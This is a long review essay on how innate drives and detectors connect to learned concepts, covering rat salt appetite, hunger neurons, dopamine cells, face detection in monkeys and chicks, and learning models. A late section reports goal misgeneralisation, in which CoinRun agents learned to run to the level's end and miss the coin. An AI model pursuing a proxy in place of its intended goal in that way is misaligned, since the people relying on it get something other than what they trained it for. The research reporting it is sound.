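In the sugar water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the magazine and open the flap before it could drink. Byrnes suggests that the predictions relevant to thirst were almost absent at the lever, several steps before the drink. Another predictor, which estimates how good things are in general, can reach much further back, but its estimates came from sessions when the rat was hungry. The rat's cortex could predict the drink, and its hypothalamus could respond to thirst, but nothing connected the two. Drinking while thirsty taught the general predictor that the combination was good.

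Byrnes thinks his account of how animals learn the value of outcomes basically agrees with Dickinson and Balleine's, but they disagree about why some behaviour adjusts immediately. Dickinson and Balleine think it does so because a signal controls the behaviour, while Byrnes thinks it does so because the outcome is near. In Byrnes's account, a rat's idea of what it is about to do can activate a trained predictor just as a sound can.

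### What would separate them

In most of these experiments the signal was also close to the outcome, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart. Balleine and colleagues describe a study in which a separately learned signal for reward increased the second action in a sequence but not the first. Dickinson and Balleine would expect this if signals mostly control the second action. Byrnes could answer that the second action is also nearer the reward.

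Evidence for two processes doesn't settle the question either. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The drug stopped signals from making the rats approach the reward, but sugar still became more palatable to them when they were hungrier. This supports a distinction between the effect of signals and the pleasure from which animals learn a reward's value, but Byrnes's account also has two kinds of predictor, which could depend on dopamine to different extents. Dopamine's role in salt appetite is also unclear. Robinson and Berridge think the nucleus accumbens helps to make the salt lever attractive, but in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), blocking dopamine receptors in that region did not reduce the appetite for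 salt itself.

A better test would give rats a single handle that they could push left or right. Pushing it left would immediately squirt salt solution into the mouth, and pushing it right would squirt something else. The handle looks the same in both cases, so it can't serve as a signal for one liquid more than the other. The experimenters would then disconnect the tubes and give the rats their first salt appetite. Byrnes's account predicts that the rats would push left more often, because salt had immediately followed that action. Dickinson and Balleine's account predicts no preference until the rats have tasted salt while they have this appetite.

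Another experiment could keep the signal but add a delay. A light would come on briefly, and the salt would arrive 30 seconds after it went out. If the rats still learned that salt follows the light, Dickinson and Balleine would expect a new salt appetite to make the light attractive, whereas Byrnes would expect little or no immediate effect. This test is less decisive, because rats learn much less well with such a delay, and a weak response might only mean that they had barely learned the connection.

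Byrnes also raises the simpler possibility that the salt experiment involved ordinary learning. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point and eaten something slightly salty at the time. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but experimenters could check it by controlling the rats' diet from birth. More recent work hasn't changed the basic picture. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) still describes responses to signals as changing directly with an animal's needs, unlike learned actions.

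### Connection and content

Both explanations concern how a drive becomes connected with something the animal has learned. Butlin used the incentive learning results to argue that hunger is not a desire, but those results don't show what hunger or thirst is about. If two rats are thirsty and only one has drunk sugar water while thirsty before, only that rat will favour the lever that earned sugar water. Yet sugar water would relieve either rat's thirst, so if thirst is a desire for fluid, the same drink would satisfy both. The first rat's experience has given its thirst a new connection, but has not necessarily changed what the thirst is about.

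The salt experiment shows that a connection can be ready before the animal has ever had the need. But the solution both tasted salty and contained sodium, so we can't tell which the appetite was for. Suppose another lever had signalled a liquid that tasted just as salty but contained no sodium. If the rats approached that lever just as eagerly, we would know that the taste was enough to connect the lever with the appetite. But, as with hunger and the sweetened jelly, we still wouldn't know whether the liquid would give the rats what they wanted.

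## Recordings, lesions and rearing studies of innate circuits

Robinson and Berridge's salt-depleted rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted any salt in that state, so something in their brains had already changed. Their behaviour doesn't show which cells changed. Recording from cells shows what they respond to, destroying or silencing part of the brain shows whether a response depends on that part, and controlling what a young animal sees shows whether the response requires experience.

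Each method can mislead when used alone. In 2005 Serge Luquet and colleagues reported that adult mice need a certain group of cells in the hypothalamus to feed, but newborn mice can lose the same cells and still feed later. If they had destroyed the cells only in newborns, they might have concluded that the cells had little to do with feeding.

### Hunger cells and the sight of food

These cells are called AgRP neurons because they make agouti-related protein. They become active when a mouse is short of energy, and activating them artificially makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. Because they respond to hormones and nutrients in the blood, most researchers thought they monitored the body's energy and gradually became less active as a hungry mouse ate.

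Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave the AgRP neurons of mice a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the light through an optical fibre in the brain. They expected the signal to fall slowly during a meal. But in mice that had fasted overnight, it fell as soon as a food pellet appeared, and on average 96% of the fall was over before the first bite. The change depended on what they offered, whether the mouse was hungry and whether it could reach the food:

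| What the mouse met | Mouse's state | Change in AgRP signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber stopper | Fasted | +5% after 5 minutes |
| Ordinary food pellet | Fasted | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Ordinary food pellet | Well fed | −5% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Fasted | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Well fed | −24% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not eat | Fasted | −39% after 2 minutes |
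| Peanut butter hidden under the cage | Fasted | −12% after 1 minute, +8% after 8 minutes |

When Chen and colleagues took a pellet away after two minutes, the signal rose again, but less than a tenth as fast as it had fallen.

The fibre collected light from many cells at once, so some might have behaved differently. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports that individual cells also changed their activity within minutes or even seconds in response to feeding and food cues. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) found the same rapid fall in response to food cues. Mice also avoided artificial activation of the cells, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant.

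Mice seem to learn at least some of these cues. Chen's mice had never encountered chocolate before the experiment. Their AgRP neurons responded to it in the first test, but the response was more than twice as fast by the fourth. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) distinguishes a fast, brief response to the sight and smell of food from a slower, lasting response to its calories, and reports that one experience of a food's nutritional value is enough to train the fast response.

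Later studies traced some of the connections involved. *Dynamic GABAergic afferent modulation of AgRP neurons* (2016) attributes part of the rapid response to inhibitory cells in the dorsomedial nucleus, a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus. Cells in another part, the paraventricular nucleus, probably help to raise AgRP activity during a fast. According to *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, that activity rises very soon after an experimenter removes the food, before the mouse's energy stores can have changed much. These studies don't show where the brain stores what a mouse has learned about chocolate. If Byrnes is right that the hypothalamus follows genetically specified rules, the learning happens elsewhere and a trained predictor sends the result to the hypothalamus.

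### What a hunger signal with learned triggers is about

If AgRP activity represents a shortage of energy, the fall in activity when a hungry mouse sees food is a mistake, because seeing food doesn't provide any energy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cells anticipate the effect of the coming meal, which stops the mouse from foraging once it has found food. On this reading, the fall is accurate if the mouse then eats and inaccurate if it can't reach the peanut butter. AgRP activity could instead be a command to look for food. The command should then stop when the mouse finds food, and we would have no reason to call the fall accurate or inaccurate.

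The mouse goes on to eat after the cells have become less active, which is puzzling. Chen and colleagues suggest that mice learn from experience that hunger returns if they find food and don't eat it. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers a different explanation. Researchers activated the cells before food was available, and the mice later preferred the foods and flavours that had followed. This preference seems to conflict with Betley's finding, but the activity could be unpleasant while it lasts and still make food more rewarding afterwards.

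The learned triggers make it harder to argue that the signal is only about cues. The mouse can keep adding new cues, as Dretske required for content about something distant, and they are all followed by nourishment. AgRP neurons are therefore a better candidate for representing food than the frog's detector. However, calories affect these cells through signals from the gut and the blood, which are cues too. When Chen and colleagues injected ghrelin, the AgRP signal rose by 71% within five minutes, although the injection had used none of the mouse's energy. The injection misleads the mouse much as a bar magnet misleads Dretske's bacteria. We can again say either that the cells misrepresented the body's needs or that they correctly registered a hormone.

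More recordings of this kind wouldn't settle the question, because firing that correlates with food also correlates with the cues for food. Even separating the two isn't enough. When the peanut butter was under the cage, the signal fell and then returned to its starting level within eight minutes. The recording would look the same whether the cells responded to a smell and then got used to it, or wrongly indicated that food was available until the mouse failed to find any.

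### Dopamine cells

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. At first the cells fired when the monkey unexpectedly got a drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired in response to the light instead of the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

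These cells respond to the light, no longer respond to the juice, and pause when the juice fails to arrive. A reward prediction error explains all three results. A light detector would not pause when juice failed to arrive, and neither would a juice detector that had stopped responding to juice. Recording only the response to the light would not have ruled out a light detector. Recordings can therefore exclude some contents if experimenters vary what the animal expects as well as what it gets.

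Later recordings showed that dopamine cells don't all respond alike. In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues reported on about 300 of these cells in mice running through a virtual T-shaped maze. Towers appeared on the left and right as a mouse ran up the stem, and it got a reward for turning towards the side with more towers. During the run, different cells responded to the mouse's position, the direction of its view or towers on one side. The cells responded much more uniformly when the reward came.

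One explanation is that each cell receives only part of the information the brain uses to estimate future reward, and signals only that part's share of the error. Suppose a mouse expects a reward of 0.5, with 0.3 based on the towers it has seen and 0.2 on its position (these numbers are invented). Another tower on the winning side raises the tower part to 0.4, so the tower cell signals an error of 0.1 and the position cell signals none. If a reward of 1 then arrives and half of it counts towards each cell, the tower cell signals 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the position cell signals 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Both cells respond to the reward, and their errors add up to 0.4, the difference between the reward and the whole estimate of 0.6.

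The mouse recordings support this explanation. Cells that preferred towers on one side responded much more strongly to a tower there if that side was already ahead, so that the tower made a reward more likely. A simple tower detector would have responded equally whichever side was ahead. The explanation also predicts that some dopamine cells will respond to the pattern on the maze walls because it is part of what the mouse sees, even though it has nothing to do with reward. If so, we can't conclude that a cell's signal is about towers or wall patterns just because its firing correlates with them. On Shea's account, each cell's signal would be about one part of the mouse's estimate.

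Hunger also changes how dopamine cells respond to learned cues. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, mice did a task with separate cues for food and water. Artificially activating AgRP neurons in five mice that already had plenty of both raised their correct performance on food trials from about 22% to 65%. It also selectively strengthened dopamine cells' response to food cues. A bodily need could make a cue attractive immediately in this way, as in the salt experiment. But these mice had presumably eaten while hungry many times, so the result doesn't show that this would work for a need an animal has never had.

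### Fast responses to faces

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) proposes that simple visual rules in the superior colliculus help connect innate social reactions with the right learned concepts. A rule for detecting faces could help connect these reactions with concepts of people, but only if the colliculus can pick out faces before the cortex has learned about them.

Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 cells, of which 216 responded to the pictures shown. The cells responded fastest to patterns of three dark blobs on a bright oval. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, proposed that the colliculus may be an innate system for detecting faces.

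Yu, Katz and colleagues tested this more strictly in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024). They showed two macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. The five groups had similar contrast, size and fineness of detail, so a preference for one group could not come from those features. Sixty milliseconds after a picture appeared, about half of 222 cells in the superior colliculus responded differently to the five groups, and almost all of these cells preferred faces. By then, a computer could use the cells' firing to tell with about 80% accuracy whether the monkey was looking at a face. The face areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to distinguish objects.

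The colliculus gets visual signals directly from the eye and also from the visual cortex, which receives them through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Yu and colleagues temporarily silenced part of this relay with a drug while recording from 114 cells in the colliculus. The cells almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. If the direct connection from the eye were enough to produce the fast face responses, those responses should have survived.

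In adult monkeys, the colliculus doesn't seem to detect faces without the cortex. The cortex's face areas are unlikely to be responsible, because they respond too late. Yu and colleagues therefore made a simple model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive visual signals, using filters for edges of various sizes and angles. The model's output distinguished faces from other things about as well as the early responses in the colliculus did.

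This is less of a problem for Byrnes than it appears, because the primary visual cortex already has an orderly map of the visual field at birth. Genes could connect places on this map to the colliculus without having to locate a learned concept. The colliculus could still help train the face areas. Richard Krauzlis, a member of Yu's team, suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit* that the circuit may drive the development of more advanced face recognition.

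The recordings from adult macaques don't show that the colliculus's preference for faces is innate, because the animals have seen many faces and the preference may come from that experience. The same caution applies to *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), which reports that some cells respond quickly to threatening expressions and others respond later to fearful ones. Recordings from newborns would be better evidence. *Face detection mechanisms* describes electrical recordings from the scalps of babies one to four days old, in which the response to a face-like pattern seemed to come partly from the cortex. If so, even the newborn response may not be purely subcortical. Babies of that age have also already seen some faces, so experience may have contributed to the response.

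### Monkeys that never saw a face

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques with almost no exposure to faces. Staff wore welders' masks when they fed and played with the infants, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The infants had toys and fur-covered surrogates that moved when the infants moved. They saw faces only in pictures during tests, which began when they were at least three months old.

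By the age of 200 days, all four monkeys raised with others had clear face patches, which are areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. The three face-deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent face patches or none, although they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes. So monkeys need to see faces to form face patches, or at least to keep them. This doesn't count against an innate face detector in the colliculus. Such a detector would turn the animal's eyes towards faces, which can't help the cortex learn about faces if there are none to see.

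The monkeys' behaviour is a greater difficulty. When Arcaro and colleagues showed them 19 pictures containing both faces and hands, the normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces and the face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. An innate circuit that directs the eyes to faces should have affected both groups. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces are important in their lives, as hands were for the monkeys raised by masked staff.

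However, the face-deprived monkeys took this test only after they were 90 days old. An innate preference might have faded by then, as it seems to in human babies. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a preference that needs faces to maintain it is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. But a brief preference could still be useful, since an infant in a normal group would see plenty of faces while it lasted.

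*Face processing in animal models* cites an earlier study of Japanese macaques by Yoichi Sugita as evidence that monkeys prefer faces even after several months without seeing any. But Arcaro and colleagues point out that the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects was not statistically significant.

The deprivation may also have done lasting harm. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys later saw faces. The missing patches might therefore reflect damage to a system that was present at birth. But the damage would have to be very specific, because the areas for hands, bodies and scenes developed normally.

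The hand patches suggest that the cortex may not need a separate innate detector for every important category. Arcaro and colleagues think infants could learn to look at faces through a general interest in movement or living things, together with the rewards that come with seeing faces. An innate circuit would still guide the learning, but it would not be specific to faces, and its cue might be movement or milk.

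### Lesions and recordings in chicks

Chicks can see and walk soon after hatching, so researchers can test them without months of deprivation. Their learned imprinting depends on a forebrain area called the intermediate medial mesopallium, or IMM. According to *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory*, destroying the IMM on both sides of the brain before training prevents imprinting, and destroying it within three hours after training erases the memory. By 26 hours after training, a second memory store can support the learned preference without the IMM.

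Chicks without an IMM still have an unlearned preference for something like a hen. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports that researchers discovered this preference because it survived the lesions. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* says that none of the forebrain lesions tried by 2011 had affected it. The learned and unlearned preferences therefore seem to depend on partly different tissue, as Byrnes assumes in his sketch of imprinting. But researchers have not found a lesion that removes the unlearned preference and leaves imprinting intact, so the unlearned preference may simply be harder to disrupt.

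Byrnes places the innate detector in the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus. The lesion results fit this, but there is less direct support for it. In one experiment, researchers used a protein that marks recently active cells to compare chicks that preferred a model jungle fowl with chicks that preferred a scrambled version. They found no significant difference in the tectum, but the IMM, which stores imprinting memories, was less active in the chicks that preferred the intact fowl. So the unlearned preference may influence the IMM even though it doesn't depend on it.

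Other recordings suggest that chicks have more than one innate detector. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, found that in chicks with no visual experience, a stuffed hen activated part of the amygdala more than a scrambled hen did. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the unlearned preference for certain kinds of movement with another area, the septum. As with the two cues for siblings, chicks' attraction to such different cues would be easier to explain if the cues were all signs of a hen or another chick.

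*Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from single cells in week-old chicks that had never seen a face. The experimenter wore a black mask, and the cages had no reflective surfaces. The chicks saw dark spots inside the outline of a head, arranged either like two eyes above a beak or in other ways. Of 540 cells in a higher processing area of the forebrain, 43 responded selectively to the face-like arrangement.

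About 20 cells would have passed this test by chance, so perhaps half of the 43 were false positives. But a computer trained on the firing of all 43 identified the face-like pattern among 11 patterns 42% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. The cells also distinguished it from an equally top-heavy row of spots, so a general preference for top-heavy patterns doesn't explain the result. Experience of faces doesn't explain it either. The chicks were a week old, so other visual experience could have contributed, though Kobylkov and colleagues argue that it couldn't explain such a specific response.

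They didn't test pictures of real hens, and it is unclear what the cells do. Roughly a third had their longest selective response after the pattern disappeared, so some may help with attention or decisions rather than with first detecting a face. A face can also belong to a predator. If the signal helps a chick find something to imprint on, on Millikan's theory it is probably about a hen, but if it helps the chick escape, it is about danger. The first is more likely, because chicks approach even a stuffed polecat. But that evidence comes from the chicks' behaviour, and the same firing would be consistent with either.

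## Computational models that turn an innate cue into a learned category

The chick's face cells might train other parts of its brain. A crude innate detector could supply a training signal, and a circuit with more inputs could learn what predicts that signal. The animal would then acquire a detailed category that the genome never had to specify or locate. Researchers can test whether this works by building a model, where, unlike in a brain, they know the strength of every connection.

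### A predictor that learns from an outline

Suppose a gosling has an innate detector that signals 1 when something with roughly the right outline is in view, and 0 otherwise. A second circuit, the predictor, also receives the mother's voice and smell. It has to predict what the detector will signal one second later.

Each input is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The predictor's output is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are present, and all the weights start at 0. After each prediction, the weights change by the delta rule:

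change in weight = α × (detector's signal − predictor's output) × input

This is the same kind of correction as the one for reward prediction errors, with α again the learning rate, except that it adjusts the weight of every input present. An absent input has a value of 0, so its weight stays the same.

The mother calls as she returns through tall grass, so her voice and smell arrive a second before her outline. Her smell also stays in the nest after she leaves. If these two situations alternate and α is 0.5, the weights change like this (the numbers are invented):

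| Step | Inputs | Output | Detector's signal a second later | New voice weight | New smell weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voice and smell | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Smell | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Voice and smell | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Smell | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Voice and smell | 0.81 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | Smell | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

The outline is never in view when the predictor makes its prediction, so the outline's weight stays at 0. After six steps, the voice alone produces an output of 0.72, and after ten visits it would produce 0.96. By then the smell's weight would have fallen to 0.02, because the smell often occurs when no outline follows.

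The predictor can become better at identifying the mother than the detector that trained it. For example, a passing box triggers the detector but doesn't make the calls that the predictor uses to recognize the mother.

### Mother, outline or firing

Suppose that after step 6 the mother calls at night, when the gosling can't see her outline. The predictor outputs 0.72, but the detector signals 0. The delta rule treats the prediction as an error and halves the voice's weight to 0.36, even though the mother is there.

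This suggests that the output is about the outline, although strictly the rule doesn't respond to the outline either. It changes the weights to make the output match the detector's firing. If the detector fired by accident with nothing in view, the weights would change just as they do when the mother appears.

On a consumer theory such as Millikan's, the output could still be about the mother. If the gosling uses the output to decide when to walk towards a sound, the content depends on how doing so helped its ancestors when their mothers were there, and the output at night was true. If the connection's function depends on what strengthened it during the gosling's life, the output is about the outline or the firing, and the output at night was false. This is the same disagreement as the one over the saccharin rat, and knowing every weight and input here doesn't settle it.

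### Learning to find hands

It is hard for a computer to learn to recognize hands from video because they change shape constantly and rarely stand out, but infants take an interest in them within months of birth. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learns to find hands by starting from "mover" events, in which something moving reaches something still and makes it move or change.

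The program divides each frame of video into small squares. It registers a mover event when a square is still for at least two seconds, motion enters and leaves it within about a second, and the square is then still again but looks different. A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence, and the program doesn't need to recognise the hand or the cup.

Ullman and colleagues used about 65 minutes of black-and-white video of people walking, gesturing and handling objects, scaled to match what a baby of three to six months could make out. The program cut out 2,500 patches around mover events and trained a standard image classifier to distinguish them from other patches nearby. Only about 65% of the patches contained hands, but 97% of the things the trained classifier picked out were hands. As with the gosling, the trained classifier made fewer false identifications than the cue used to train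 it.

At this stage the classifier found only 2% of the hands in the video, mostly hands that were grasping something. The program found more by following each hand for up to two seconds as it changed shape, and by learning where hands usually are relative to the face and arms. It could learn a new shape from a hand in a familiar position, and a new position from a hand with a familiar shape. After three rounds, it did almost as well as a version trained on hands that people had labelled.

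To find out whether mover events were necessary, Ullman and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the first 2,500 patches:

| How the program chose patches | Patches containing hands |
|---|---|
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Any motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

Motion in general was the best of the alternatives to mover events, but it worked much less well. With each classifier set to find 2% of the hands, the one trained on motion was right 27% of the time, compared with 91% for one trained on mover events from the same videos. Ullman and colleagues also trained a classifier on film of a person's own hands, taken from near the person's head. It was right less than 5% of the time about other people's hands handling objects.

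The program also used mover events to learn to detect where people were looking. People tend to look at an object just before they touch it, so the program paired the face at the start of each event with the direction from the face to the event. It could then estimate the gaze direction of people it had not seen before almost as accurately as two human observers.

Besides a sensitivity to mover events, the program was given an existing face detector, the ability to track moving things, and a method for connecting hands to faces through other parts of the body. Newborns' face detector is probably much cruder than the program's. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants' sensitivity to mover events is innate or learned very early.

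The program shows that these ingredients are enough to learn to find hands from about an hour of video. Babies may still learn differently, because a different set of ingredients might also be enough. The findings from the face-deprived monkeys described earlier are consistent with the program's way of learning, since the monkeys developed brain areas for hands, and the hands of masked staff moved many of the things around them.

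Ullman and colleagues suggest a more direct test. If young monkeys regularly saw a mechanical device moving objects, the parts of their brains that respond to hands might come to respond to the device too. That would be good evidence that brains use mover events. But we could still say either that the monkeys mistook the device for a hand or that their category had always been "thing that moves other things".

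Ullman and colleagues conclude that a complex concept can be "neither learned on its own nor innate". Once acquired, such a concept may help an infant learn the next one. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) notes that infants use the direction of someone's gaze to predict what that person will do, and that they seem to need to understand "in front" and "behind" before they can learn about containment.

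### Byrnes's trained predictors

Byrnes's trained predictors work like the gosling's, with input from the cortex and a fixed output line. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he uses fear of spiders as an example. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to something skittering and makes the person jittery. A predictor learns which thoughts accompany this reaction, so that later just hearing that there is a spider behind the chair sets it off.

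This is a plausible answer to the argument from addresses. The genome can connect the predictor's output line to the fear circuits in advance because the line is in the same place in everyone. It doesn't have to specify which cortical neurons will stand for spiders, since learning selects them by adjusting the weights.

Byrnes also thinks that a predictor's output can trigger the innate reaction. This would help the gosling at night, when its mother's voice would set off the innate signal, making the prediction come true and letting the voice keep its weight. This self-triggering also counts against the view that the output is about the innate signal's firing, because a prediction that makes itself true could never be false.

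One reader objected that if a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement, the predictor should make a person who sees this afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes agrees that it will, slightly. The bike, the basement and the poor light each become weak evidence of danger, but the predictor's response to a different bike in a bright room is too small to notice. If the person then sees many bikes without spiders, this weak association should fade, as the smell's weight did in the gosling's nest.

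The second circuit in Byrnes's sketch of imprinting is a predictor of this kind, with a learning rate that falls to zero when the critical period ends. Fear of strangers, another example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, needs a predictor that reduces a reaction. An innate detector responds to people in general and makes a child wary by default. The predictor learns which people are safe and calms the child when one of them appears. The genome doesn't have to specify what a stranger looks like, because a stranger is a person the predictor has learned nothing about.

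All these proposals face the objection that learned concepts change. Suppose a group of neurons stands for the mother's voice when the critical period ends, and further learning makes the same neurons respond to wind. The gosling's predictor can no longer adjust, so the gosling would start following the wind. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes was unsure whether letting the predictor continue to adjust somewhat would solve this, because it might begin to respond to patterns in noise. He suggested that if imprinting wears off, an older goose might rely on a different mechanism, such as a desire to be with very familiar geese.

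Byrnes has since argued that the connections between neurons and concepts must stay fairly stable after early childhood, because adults can understand decades-old memories. This is reasonable evidence about adult humans but weaker evidence about a gosling, whose predictor stops learning within a day of hatching, before the gosling has done most of its learning about the world.

### Reading another person's feelings

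The reaction to Rita's insulting remark is harder to explain than a fear of spiders, because no innate detector responds to another person's low opinion. Byrnes proposes a predictor that learns from a person's own feelings and then responds briefly to someone else's.

People have learned concepts of their own bodily feelings, such as being tense or angry. Byrnes proposes a predictor that receives these concepts as input and learns to predict an innate signal of the person's actual bodily state. In the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls it an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of one's own body). It finds the cortical patterns that accompany, for example, real anger.

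Byrnes proposes that the predictor's learning rate is zero when the person isn't paying attention to their own body. Suppose the concept of anger has a weight of 1 and the person is reading a novel with a furious hero. The concept might be active at 0.8 while the reader's own anger is only 0.1. If the predictor kept learning and α were 0.5, the weight would fall by 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, and after enough novels the predictor would barely respond to anger.

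Suppose that Rita turns to the listener and frowns. Her face and voice set off innate detectors, which trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. For a fraction of a second, this reflex disconnects the listener's concepts of feelings from the listener's own body. The concepts can then respond to whatever else the listener is thinking about. In this case that is Rita, and her frown activates the concept of displeasure. The predictor responds to this concept as it would to the listener's own displeasure. Its output passes through a gate that opens only during the reflex, so the innate circuits can treat that output as a sign that someone else is displeased.

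Other innate signals then determine how Rita's displeasure feels to the listener. It feels bad if the listener's brain has classed her as a friend and good if it has classed her as an enemy. The feeling is stronger when the encounter seems important. Byrnes used to think that people crave admiration mainly from those they admire, but he now thinks the importance of the encounter matters more, which would explain why people care about the approval of a boss they only mildly like.

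Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces the drive to feel liked. The reflex is especially active when someone makes eye contact with the listener or starts talking, and that person is usually thinking about the listener at those moments. The listener therefore learns to want others to feel pleasure when they think about him or her.

On this account, the innate circuit receives something close to "someone is displeased", not the thought that Rita considers the listener stupid. Byrnes accepts this consequence. He says that innate social reactions can respond directly to what others seem to feel, but not to what they think or see, because the hypothalamus and brainstem could not use the information that someone is looking at a saxophone.

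The proposal also shows why the teacher alone may not determine content. The predictor learned entirely from the listener's own feelings. If this training determines what its output is about, the output is false whenever Rita is displeased and the listener isn't. On a consumer theory, the output can be about Rita while the gate is open, because the circuits beyond the gate use it to respond to other people. The consumer theory better explains what the circuit is for, if the circuit exists.

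There is little evidence that this mechanism exists. Byrnes is very confident about innate detectors and trained predictors, but less confident about each later step. He cites a 2014 study in which rats freed only the restrained rats they were friendly towards, but notes that a simpler reward, such as hearing a happy squeak, might explain results like this. He also notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which counts against the idea that these intuitions depend mainly on innate responses to facial expressions.

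A reader doubted that thinking "she's happy" has enough in common with being happy for one predictor to respond to both. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share the concept of juggling. His example shows that people can use one concept for themselves and others, but it doesn't show that the shared part would activate the predictor strongly enough.

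Byrnes doesn't know where the concept finder is, and he only guesses that the social attention reflex is in the hypothalamus. He suggests finding the cells that detect other people and then testing the cells they connect to, one group at a time. He has published the proposal as diagrams rather than a working program, so unlike Ullman's model, it doesn't yet show that its ingredients are enough.

### Agents that ran past the coin

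In the models so far, the teacher responds to a cue and the learner may do better than the teacher. Experiments with artificial agents show that the learner can also do worse. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right, and the agent gets a reward for reaching it.

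*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the hazards competently but tended to run to the right-hand end and miss the coin. They had learned to pursue something that accompanied the coin during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

Measuring only how often an agent gets the coin can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Researchers who watched the trained agent saw it pass the coin and keep moving right.

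The reward in these experiments was for the coin itself, so even a perfectly accurate teacher didn't make the agent learn about the target. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found evidence that an agent's internal state might not represent the coin at all. The paper tried to use that state to decide when an agent should ask for help, but the agent asked only after it had made mistakes.

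More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it wherever it was placed. Moving the coin separated it from the end of the level, just as the smell left in the nest separated smell from the mother's arrival. A gosling that sees only a box during the critical period has no such variation to learn from.

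### Whether language models have grounded content

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Harnad considers them ungrounded, but the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, using the same ideas about information and function that philosophers apply to the frog.

They argue that a model's internal states can be about the world if they carry information about it and have acquired the function of doing so. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because people who have dealt with the world wrote the text the model is trained on, so the text's patterns carry information about the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written.

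The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting text seems to give a model only the function of getting the next word right. Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on a later stage of training, in which people rank the model's answers, partly by how truthful they are. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its scores become the reward for the first. They argue that this gives the language model the function of producing true statements, and that a false answer is therefore a misrepresentation. They don't claim that the model understands what it produces.

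Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's solution of connecting symbols to the senses links one representation to another without explaining why the sensory representation is about anything. They imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people ever perceived and did. Its words would be connected in detail to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world.

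Harnad defines categories by what one has to do with their members, so he could reply that a model trained on recordings isn't affected by the consequences of acting, as a person is when they eat the wrong berry and get sick.

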